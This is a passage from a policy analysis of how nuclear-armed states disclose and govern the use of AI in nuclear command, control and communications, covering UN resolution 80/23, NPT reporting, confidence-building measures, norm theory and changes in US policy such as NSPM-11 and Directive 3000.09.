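| Channel | Nuclear-armed states that take part | Must they disclose anything about AI? | Does anyone check? | Main result on AI in NC3 |
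| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The five that the treaty recognises | No | No, but other members can ask questions | American, French and Russian statements on human control in 2026 |
| Talks among those five | The same five | No | No | No joint text |
| Bilateral talks | Two at a time | No | Inspectors have counted missiles, but not examined launch software | US–China affirmation of November 2024 |
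| Summits on responsible military AI | Different ones each time | No | No | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
| UN General Assembly | All nine | No | No | Resolution 80/23, December 2025 |

### Reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

NPT members have unequal duties to disclose. States without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five nuclear powers have no comparable duty to report on their weapons, doctrines or command systems. They report under a political commitment in the action plan agreed at the treaty's 2010 review conference. The plan calls for regular reports from every member (Action 20) and encourages the five to agree on a standard form and to provide information voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security" (Action 21). The five agreed on common headings and used them in their 2014 reports,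 but each state decides what to write under them.

Nobody audits the reports, but diplomats can question them at the treaty's meetings, and anyone can compare their wording from year to year. Such a comparison shows that the United States had dropped "all actions critical to" from its promise by 2026. In November 2025, New Zealand's delegate told a UN committee that the five were engaging more on transparency, but that her country had yet to see evidence of new steps, such as additional figures. Her remark comes from an automatically generated transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

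However, these reports have been a fairly useful source on AI. The American, French and Russian statements of 2026 all appeared in them, but each government gave only a sentence or two of principle and left out the procedures behind it.

The review conference that was due to consider the reports ended in May 2026 without consensus, as had those of 2015 and 2022 (Jiji Press, 2026). The national reports remain valid, because a state can submit one without anyone's consent. But the members lost a chance to ask all five powers for the same information. Because they did not agree to add AI to the standard headings, a government that prefers not to discuss it can omit it without leaving a conspicuous blank.

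India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so none of them reports through this channel.

### Talks among the five and in pairs

The five NPT nuclear powers have also met since 2009 in the P5 process, which they take turns coordinating. It has no secretariat and no public minutes. This privacy is an advantage, since an official may explain in a closed room what he would never write down for 190 governments. The five have produced a glossary of nuclear terms and, in January 2022, issued a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The statement did not mention AI. In 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put human control into practice, which suggests that they have not used the P5 process for this either.

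Two states can disclose more to each other than five can, because each can demand something in return for what it reveals. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data on missiles and bombers and inspected each other's bases, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty did not cover the software used to warn of attack or transmit launch orders.

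In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of some missile launches. They also agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty might apply if an AI model reported missiles that did not exist. But the state that has the false alarm decides whether it was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979, a training tape caused a false alarm in the American warning system. Newspapers had already reported it by the time Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain.

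American and Chinese officials have much less practice. They held a rare meeting on arms control in November 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That July China suspended the arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two presidents issued their sentence on human control four months later, while the talks were still suspended, but experts would have to settle what it covers.

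India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests and exchange lists of nuclear sites every January. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The agreement on missile tests did not help because it covers only ballistic missiles. A duty to report on AI could fail in the same way if its drafters listed only today's systems and a state later adopted a different kind.

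### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) in 2023. Governments attend alongside companies and researchers, and each government decides at the end whether to endorse the closing document. Governments do not have to report afterwards on what they did to follow it.

The summits' main contribution on nuclear weapons is the 2024 blueprint. Pakistan's endorsement was especially valuable because Pakistan is outside the NPT. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint, and Russia did not take part. Support had shrunk by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

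### What the General Assembly asked for

Every nuclear-armed state has a seat in the UN General Assembly, which can make recommendations to its members but cannot bind them. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. The Assembly adopted the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually called resolution 80/23, on 1 December.

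In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce suspicion between states, such as notifications or exchanges of doctrine. The fourth put the subject on the provisional agenda for the autumn of 2026.

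Paragraph 2 is the one about disclosure. In it the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to do three things:

- adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and oversight
- affirm and put into operation in the same policies that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons"
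- inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about these measures and how they implement them, "without prejudice to national security".

The security exception repeats the 2010 wording. Grammatically, it applies only to informing forums, not to publishing policies, so a strict reader could conclude that the Assembly wanted the policies published regardless of security concerns. A state could still reply that nothing in the paragraph is compulsory.

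"Operationalizing" is the hardest part of the paragraph to satisfy. Several governments had already affirmed human control, but none had published the instructions for carrying it out. A short policy stating which officer must approve what might satisfy the request. On a broader reading, the Assembly was asking for implementing rules, most of which are secret.

"Initiate decisions" could also cover software that starts the process of deciding without making the decision, such as a program that automatically calls the president's advisers whenever a warning score passes a threshold. The US–China affirmation allows this, but a state that followed paragraph 2 might have to put an officer between the score and the call.

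It is also unclear which states the Assembly was addressing. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for the five powers that tested a weapon before 1967. If the Assembly meant the term in that sense, it did not ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish anything, although the demand in the first paragraph is not limited to those five powers.

Mexico's delegate assured the committee that the text proposed no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). As a result, states have no form to fill in and no deadline, and no office checks whether they reply. Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it did not explain what human control requires in the nuclear field or how the follow-up should work.

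### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

| State | Vote | Had it publicly endorsed human control by then? | Main reason for its vote |
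| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | Yes | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| United Kingdom | Against | Yes | The same, in a joint statement |
| France | Against | Yes | The same, in a joint statement |
| Russia | Against | No known statement | Premature, undefined terms, wrong forum |
| North Korea | Against | No | No listed explanation |
| Israel | Against | No | No listed explanation |
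| China | Abstained | Yes | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | Yes, when explaining this vote | Undefined concepts, benefits of AI |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Yes | Narrow scope, different disclosure practices |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The committee vote on 31 October had been almost the same, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

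Russia made the fullest case against the resolution. Its delegate argued that states should not separate nuclear uses of AI from the wider strategic balance, and that mainly nuclear-armed states should discuss such a sensitive matter. He also called the initiative premature because governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

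France, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed the resolution only briefly in their *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their promise of human control and involvement. They did not mention its call to publish policies.

RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. China had set out its general view of nuclear transparency the day before the committee vote, when it explained its opposition to a different resolution, led by Japan. It argued that states with different arsenals, policies and security problems cannot meet a uniform standard, and that each should disclose information voluntarily according to its own conditions.

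According to RSIS, Pakistan raised a related objection to this resolution, that the text overlooked how differently nuclear-armed states manage NC3 and disclose information about it. A common expectation of openness does carry more risk for some states than for others. The United States already publishes handbooks on nuclear safeguards and has a large force that would survive many disclosures. A state with fewer weapons, which relies more on hiding them, may lose more from a description of how orders reach its launchers. This is a good reason to withhold the details of implementation mechanisms, but a poor reason to withhold a sentence on who decides, which Pakistan had already published.

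Pakistan also complained that the resolution covered only NC3, although AI creates nuclear risks elsewhere. In the committee's debate on other disarmament measures, Pakistan had warned that AI-enabled weapons could raise those risks by lowering the threshold for using force and speeding up war. In a separate written submission to the UN on military AI, it listed surveillance and decision support among the uses it saw as already spreading. A rule about NC3 would not reassure a government whose main fear is that a neighbour's ordinary surveillance will find its missiles.

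In its explanation, India (2025) accepted that AI in NC3 raises questions and said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it wanted more discussion of concepts that states interpret differently, thought AI might improve NC3, and did not want the technology as a whole stigmatised.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that records these votes, does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes. North Korea told the committee while discussing other texts, though, that no resolution should put its possession of nuclear weapons up for discussion.

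### Why promise human control and reject a call to publish?

France, Britain and the United States voted against a call to publish a policy of human control, yet they restated that policy when explaining their vote. China and Pakistan had also endorsed human control but did not vote in favour.

Some analysts think these states wanted to keep their freedom to automate. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, attributes their opposition to fear of future commitments that could limit their strategy. RSIS similarly suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025), an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Bjertén and Varella see "grave danger" in how the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies voted.

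One of the separate votes gives this view some support. Eight states voted in the full Assembly against the paragraph that merely put the subject on the next agenda. That paragraph could not have exposed a secret or restricted a weapon, so they must have objected to the discussion itself or to where it would take place.

The official Western explanation accurately describes the text. The Assembly acknowledged only AI's benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and ignored uses like detecting intruders in a command network. But Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint and voted in favour, while Japan, which also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. The missing benefits can explain why a government disliked the resolution, but not why it voted against it.

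The resolution was also broader than the promises these governments had made. Its first paragraph applies to whole NC3 systems, while the Western formula covers only "critical" actions and the US–China affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A French or British official could sincerely support the national promise and still worry that a vote for the broader text would later count as accepting it. Negotiators might have solved this by copying the narrower wording into the operative paragraphs, though that would have weakened the resolution further. Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had already sacrificed much of their ambition for the sake of common ground, and that the nuclear powers had still not supported the text.

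Nuclear-armed states may also have objected to states without nuclear weapons setting the terms, and Russia came close to saying so. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem to have had no objection in principle to the UN discussing military AI, though they withheld their support when the subject was their own nuclear command.

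The United States opposed the broader resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". American hostility to UN rules on AI would be enough to explain the American vote, whatever Washington thinks about AI in NC3, but it would not explain the French or British votes.

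The votes alone do not show how much the call to publish mattered. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all asked for votes on the text or parts of it, but the Assembly voted separately only on the agenda item and on a passage about AI's technical flaws, not on paragraph 2. A government that welcomed publication but opposed the rest of the text could have asked for a separate vote on that paragraph, but none did.

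These governments were most likely content to publish a principle in their own words but did not want outsiders to judge how they carry it out. This fits the three Western powers' decision to repeat their promise while voting no, and the secrecy about NC3 procedures, which predates AI. Nothing in the vote shows that any of them wants a machine to decide on a launch, but a government that wanted to remove an officer from missile warning would have had the same reason to vote no.

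The resolution split the nuclear powers from some of their usual supporters. Only nine states opposed it, while fifty opposed another resolution that day on reducing nuclear danger. Many American allies presumably opposed that one but abstained on this one. Australia voted in favour to signal that it expects human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and openness about nuclear doctrine. Allies can also raise these expectations in private meetings, where a complaint from Australia probably carries more weight with the US government than a UN resolution.

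### From the vote to December 2026

Within five months, three states that had refused to support the resolution did part of what it asked. India made its statement on human control to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, and Russia and the United States made theirs to the NPT conference that spring. Both are the kind of forum the Assembly had in mind.

The resolution may not have caused these statements. India had already stated its position when it abstained, and the United States was repeating an old policy. Russia had dismissed declarations without agreed definitions as speculative, but then published one. It may have been responding to pressure from states such as Brazil, or it may have wanted to write its own commitment. None of the three governments described an implementation mechanism, so they have not addressed the harder part of paragraph 2.

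Supporters of disclosure between states had hoped to use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Zimbabwe (2025) wanted the nuclear powers to account for their disarmament to the whole international community at the treaty's review conferences. When the review conference failed in May, states lost the most obvious place to agree on how the nuclear powers would do this, and the next conference would normally be five years away.

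The subject returned to the Assembly's provisional agenda in the autumn, but it is unclear whether anyone produced a successor to resolution 80/23. The session was not promising for agreement on nuclear matters. Jiji Press reported that in October China and Russia voted against Japan's annual disarmament resolution, while the United States and France abstained. The resolution still passed in committee with 150 votes.

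The latest call came from parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021. At their first review conference, 75 states asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned about the dangers of AI and other new technologies in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu-language news report published on 5 December.

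Parties to the ban treaty must declare whether they have owned nuclear weapons or host another state's. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty produces no information about how such states command their weapons. The December appeal adds political pressure and keeps the subject under discussion after the failure in May, but it gives the nuclear powers no new reason to respond.

### What further measures would disclose

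The Assembly asked for confidence-building measures but did not specify any. Diplomats and researchers have suggested several, and others would be natural extensions of existing agreements. These measures differ greatly in how much they would reveal to a rival.

| Measure | What other states would learn | What they still would not know | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint pledge by the five NPT powers | That all five accept the same sentence | What the sentence covers | False comfort |
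| Shared definitions | What each government thinks it has promised | Whether practice matches | Very little |
| Declaration for each function of NC3 | Where AI is in use and where a person must approve | Thresholds, suppliers, model details | Gaps may point to sensitive uses |
| Notice of false alarms involving AI | That a system failed, and perhaps why | Failures the state hid | Attackers may learn what fools it |
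| National safety reviews with public summaries | Which kinds of fault reviewers looked for | The faults they found | Small, if the summary is careful |
| Shared missile-warning data | What the other side's sensors detect | How its software judges the data | Reveals gaps in sensor coverage |

A joint pledge would be the easiest option to negotiate but the least informative. Getting Russia and China to accept the same wording as the Western powers would have some value, but separate versions of the promise are already public. Agreed definitions would tell other governments more. If the five NPT nuclear-weapon states added "human control" to their glossary and recorded where they disagreed, other governments could at least learn whether Russia thinks the term covers missile warning. Agreed definitions would also remove one of the objections Russia and India have to the UN text.

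A declaration for each function would come closest to what paragraph 2 requires. An invented entry might read: "We use machine learning to filter radar data. An officer approves every assessment before it leaves the warning centre, in peace and in war." This would not disclose the radar, the software or the alarm threshold. It would also suit states with different disclosure practices. Pakistan, for example, could complete the entry without revealing how many weapons it has or where they are. Governments would find "in peace and in war" the hardest part to write, but if they left it out, other states would probably suspect a wartime exception.

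Notifying a rival of false alarms would be most useful in a crisis, when the rival might see bombers taking off and not know that a faulty model had prompted it. Washington and Moscow could build on their 1971 agreement by stating explicitly that its term "unidentified objects" includes false targets created by software. They could report an error immediately but disclose its technical cause only after repairing it. Other pairs of states, notably the United States and China, would need a new agreement. A government might still hide an embarrassing failure, and a rival might mistake a true notice for an attempt to hide preparations for war.

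The Nuclear Threat Initiative has encouraged other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own versions of the American failsafe review. They could do so without negotiating or admitting foreign visitors. Even without a public summary, a review could make a country's weapons safer, which benefits its rivals too. A summary would reassure those rivals only if it addressed specific questions, such as whether the reviewers had tested officers' willingness to overrule a model.

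Sharing warning data is the most ambitious idea, and a precedent for it also began with fear of faulty software. In 1999 officials worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings. From late December until mid-January, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data with direct lines to Moscow. When Russia fired short-range missiles at Chechnya on New Year's Eve, the officers saw the launches on their screens, and the Russians did not need to inspect American software to do so.

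A similar centre could provide a check on AI, since officers who doubted their own model could ask what the other side's sensors had detected. It would work badly if both sides used models with the same weakness, or if one side supplied false data in preparation for an attack. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, largely because the two governments could not settle who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for accidents.

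## How norms on permitted and prohibited uses form and change

Governments' promises about human control of nuclear weapons have little legal force, so their effect depends largely on whether officials come to regard an automated nuclear decision as improper. A norm is a shared expectation of this kind, whether or not it is also law. The American record from 2022 to 2026 is a good example of how a norm forms. The US government stated a rule, persuaded other states to accept parts of it, made it a prohibition for its own agencies and then withdrew the prohibition.

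### Three theories of norms

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe the life cycle of a norm. It emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough governments do, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads in a cascade, as others join partly to protect their reputations. In the last stage, officials have internalised the norm and follow it out of habit, no longer arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and they add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. These were the states that made or used the weapons in the case of landmines, and are the nine nuclear-armed states in the case of AI in nuclear command.

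Reputation is a strong motive when others can see what a state does. If practice is secret, a government can improve its reputation by endorsing a rule without changing what it does, so this theory predicts that endorsement will spread faster than compliance. Secrecy also makes the last stage hard to recognise. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the justifications officials give and the disapproval violations provoke, and observers can find neither when a violation stays secret.

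Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) asks why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also did not use them against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. She argues that pressure from protest movements and non-nuclear governments fostered a belief that nuclear use is wrong, against the wishes of some American leaders. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. Much of her evidence comes from records of private meetings, which historians could read only decades later.

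Nobody can hide a nuclear explosion, so everyone knows that the taboo on using nuclear weapons has held, and each further year strengthens it. But a state could secretly remove an officer from its missile-warning procedure. Its leaders would not have to fear public outrage, and only their own beliefs and those of their staff would hold them back. Tannenwald's theory therefore predicts that a norm of human control would be weaker than the taboo, unless officials privately think automation is wrong.

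She also describes a "permissive" effect, in which the taboo marked out nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible and so made other very destructive weapons seem more acceptable. A firm rule against using AI in the final decision could likewise make its use in every earlier step look harmless.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), argue that norms can also arise without anyone proposing them. Engineers and operators decide what counts as adequate human control whenever they design or use a weapon, and choices they repeat often enough become the standard. Bode's later work with Tom Watts on air defence gives a clear example. The American Patriot system can fire automatically unless an operator stops it within seconds. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.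 Armed forces kept using such systems, and a few seconds of supervision came to be accepted as human control, although no government had argued that it should be.

On this theory, secrecy hides the process from outsiders but does not slow it down. Suppose an officer in a warning centre takes two minutes to check each alarm against the raw data. New software then does most of the checking, and the officer's time falls to 40 seconds and later to ten. Trainers start to mark officers down for overruling the software, because it is usually right. A human stays in the loop throughout, so the government can truthfully repeat its promise to keep one there. A public norm can therefore stand for years while secret practice moves away from it.

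### How the formula spread

The American promise began with a few officials, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said it was profoundly wrong to summarize what he and the commission he worked for had wanted as "no AI in NC3", as is commonly done. He thinks AI belongs throughout NC3 and will greatly help with early warning and detection.

Journalists often reported a wider rule than the one proposed. In February 2023 DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the American proposal as a call to keep AI from any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, and its full headline extended this to "nuclear command and control". The proposal required only human control and involvement in critical actions. Citizens who read such reports may think the norm is stricter than any government has accepted, which could help a government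 that quietly automates parts of nuclear command and control that the actual norm never covered.

After Britain and France joined the United States in 2022, American diplomats turned to China and Russia. In May 2024 Paul Dean, then a senior arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from both countries, The Japan Times reported.

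That September, a version of the formula reached many more governments at the summit on military AI in Seoul. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, counts 60 that signed the closing text. That is about 31% of United Nations members, just under Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold.

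China's behaviour is harder to explain. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, it joined more than 50 states in a broad call to keep humans responsible for military decisions that use AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. It did not sign the Seoul text, which included the nuclear formula, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden on a sentence that covered only the nuclear decision.

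China may have objected to the longer formula because it covered the information behind a decision as well as the decision, or it may have preferred to make a nuclear promise directly to the United States rather than sign a text that other governments had drafted. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the US–China sentence was much simpler and less expansive than the American one, and that he would not call it an agreement. He considered it a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. McGuire stressed how rarely China says anything about nuclear policy. Neither of these American participants described what Chinese officials had asked for or who had proposed the wording, so their accounts do not settle why China rejected the longer formula.

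China may have agreed to the sentence for the sake of its reputation, since it gained a share of the credit for responsible behaviour and committed itself to very little. A simpler explanation also fits the facts: China had no intention of letting a machine decide and saw no harm in saying so. Vaddi thought both countries share the same intent. On that view, diplomacy revealed an expectation that both governments already had, and they still have to do the hard work of deciding what it requires. He noted that this would mean finding out how each country's forces are adopting AI, which both keep secret.

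### The clause that disappeared in 2023

The United States had also tried to make the formula part of a general code for military AI. On 16 February 2023, at the summit in The Hague, the State Department unveiled a political declaration with 12 proposed practices, including that states should maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to nuclear decisions. A State Department spokesman said the declaration was meant to begin building an international consensus. At that stage it was the work of the US government alone.

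By 1 November, when Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, the list had shrunk to ten practices and no longer included the nuclear one. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reprint the final text and comment on it paragraph by paragraph. They do not mention the missing clause, although Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, urged the United States to push for consensus on the nuclear norms it had removed. This implies that consensus was lacking, but CNAS does not identify who disagreed.

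No official explanation seems to be public, so the reason can only be inferred. Britain and France probably did not object, since they had already accepted almost identical words in 2022. Some non-nuclear governments may have disliked a sentence on how to use nuclear weapons properly because it could seem to legitimize their use. But 60 states accepted similar words in Seoul less than a year later, so this objection cannot have been very widespread. American officials may also have decided that most of the governments they wanted to recruit had no nuclear decisions to control, and that it made more sense to pursue the clause with China and Russia. That would fit Dean's appeal and the talks with China. Washington may instead have hoped that a shorter list would bring those two countries into the declaration, but neither joined.

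The declaration still covers some nuclear systems despite the deletion. According to Steene and Jenks, "military AI capabilities" includes software that supports decisions, which would naturally cover a model that assesses missile warnings. Endorsing states should test such a model throughout its life, train its users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it does not work as intended. Their own defence personnel should be able to audit it, but the commentary states explicitly that this does not extend to outsiders.

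The endorsing states also promised to "release appropriate information" on how they carry out these practices. That promise could be more useful to people outside government than the lost clause, which covered control but not disclosure. However, each state decides what is appropriate. The declaration gained 31 more endorsers by losing its most specific sentence, which shows how a norm can become less specific as it spreads.

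### A prohibition for American agencies

On 24 October 2024, about three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on the use of AI in national security. A public framework released with it listed uses of AI forbidden to American agencies. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quotes the nuclear item, which barred agencies from using AI to "remove" a human from the loop at any step critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

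The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already stated that the United States would keep a human in the loop. The framework made this a requirement for agencies, with no option of a waiver, which some of its other requirements allowed. A program manager who wanted to remove an officer from a critical step would have had to persuade the White House to change the rule.

Taken literally, the word "remove" meant that the ban protected existing human roles but did not require adding a human to a step that was already automatic, such as filtering radar clutter. It is less clear how the ban applied to a new system that never had a human at a given step. To apply it, an official would have needed to know where humans were in the loop in October 2024, and that information was largely secret.

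The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy as a whole contained few substantive safeguards and let agencies decide for themselves how to manage most risks. It also criticised the lack of independent oversight. The nuclear ban had no such oversight either, so outsiders could read the rule but could not find out whether an agency had broken it. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which the public text, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions in its opening.

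### What NSPM-11 took away

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so the natural reading is that its list of prohibited uses was rescinded too. The public text of the new memorandum has no nuclear clause. It orders a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, "to address sensitive national security issues".

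Less than six weeks earlier, at the treaty conference that opened on 27 April, the same administration had presented a report promising to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The White House did not mention nuclear weapons when it explained the change. Its *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. The administration therefore most likely dropped the nuclear prohibition as part of a package it disliked for other reasons. But the drafters wrote other prohibitions into the new text, against using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and could have kept a sentence on nuclear weapons as well.

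Two definitions in NSPM-11 have some bearing on the missing rule. Trump requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This describes a human on the loop, a weaker requirement than the one he rescinded. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority. A lawyer could argue that this prohibits a machine from giving orders, although the drafters were probably thinking of AI companies that wanted a say in how the military used their products.

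Opinions differ on how much changed overall. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the commitment to civil liberties lip service. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

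For nuclear weapons, the United States lost its only published order that expressly forbade agencies to remove humans from the critical steps and allowed no waiver. It also lost its most convincing answer to foreign diplomats who asked how it was carrying out its promise.

Several other commitments remain. The promise in the treaty report still stands, nobody has replaced the 2022 posture review, and Section 1638 is still law, including its recommendation that AI not undermine positive human action. The older public rules on nuclear safety, such as the requirement for an authenticated order, never depended on NSM-25. All of these would hinder a president who wanted a machine to launch missiles, but they are a much smaller obstacle to a program that only scores warnings.

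The main unknown is what the annex says. It might restate the prohibition word for word, narrow it to the final decision, allow exceptions in wartime, or not deal with nuclear weapons at all. No public information indicates which, or whether officials finished it on time. The old annex may also have contained nuclear rules, and if it did, nobody outside government can tell whether they lapsed. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on AI governance for national security systems, again within 90 days, which could include a nuclear rule.

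In the best case, the classified annex repeats the ban, so American agencies are bound as tightly as before and the change adds no danger inside the United States. Even then, secrecy would prevent China from imitating the rule and senators from quoting it at open hearings.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the latest version outsiders can read is from January 2023. The revision could be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. A 2 December article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets out the deadlines for the Pentagon's new drone command without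 mentioning a new directive, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

The directive's history shows how publishing a rule can help to create a norm, since other states can then copy or reject it. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy when it issued the original directive in 2012, and many others have developed positions since. But dozens of states expressed interest in a treaty that would go well beyond American policy by banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

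Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. According to the Department of Defense's summary, its requirements include realistic testing and a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March that the directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean a human in the loop. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official in June as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of current practice, but it is wrong as a description of what the directive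 requires. A reader who relied on it would not notice if practice moved from in the loop to on the loop, because the directive already allows both.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 appeared. He asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and set a deadline of 26 June (Gallego, 2026). None of his six questions concerned nuclear weapons. NOTUS reported several days later that he had not received a reply.

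The revision is mostly of marginal relevance to nuclear command. The directive governs weapons, so on most readings it would not cover a model that assesses missile warnings or drafts options. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, argues that the new version should treat the software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon could then extend its reviews to the kind of software that may eventually inform nuclear decisions. It could also exempt such software by adjusting a definition, and most readers would not notice either change.

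### How long different instruments last

| Instrument | Example | Who can change it | Would outsiders notice? | Record to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 1638 | Congress and the president | Yes | In force for almost two years |
| Presidential memorandum | NSM-25 and its framework | Any president, alone | Yes, except for the annex | Lasted 19 months |
| Departmental directive | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | If they publish the new version | Ten years to its 2023 revision; the next is overdue or unpublished |
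| Joint statement | US–China affirmation, 2024 | Either government can disown or ignore it | Only if one disowns it | Neither is known to have disowned it |
| Habit | Two people check a launch order | Trainers, engineers and crews, often gradually | Seldom | Decades |

A statute is the hardest of these rules to remove, but Congress could pass Section 1638 only as a recommendation. The framework's prohibition was much stricter, but a president ended it with a single signature. Presidents can issue and revoke such rules without persuading anyone else, so these rules can be stricter than statutes but are easier to remove.

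Directives can last longer than presidential memoranda because they are technical and attract little political attention. Directive 3000.09 stayed in force through two changes of president before its 2023 revision. It is now losing this advantage because NSPM-11 requires an annual review, the first fixed schedule the directive has had, according to CSIS. Frequent revision could keep the text current with the technology, but each review is also a chance to relax its restrictions. The nuclear formula would be in a similar position if it were ever part of a directive.

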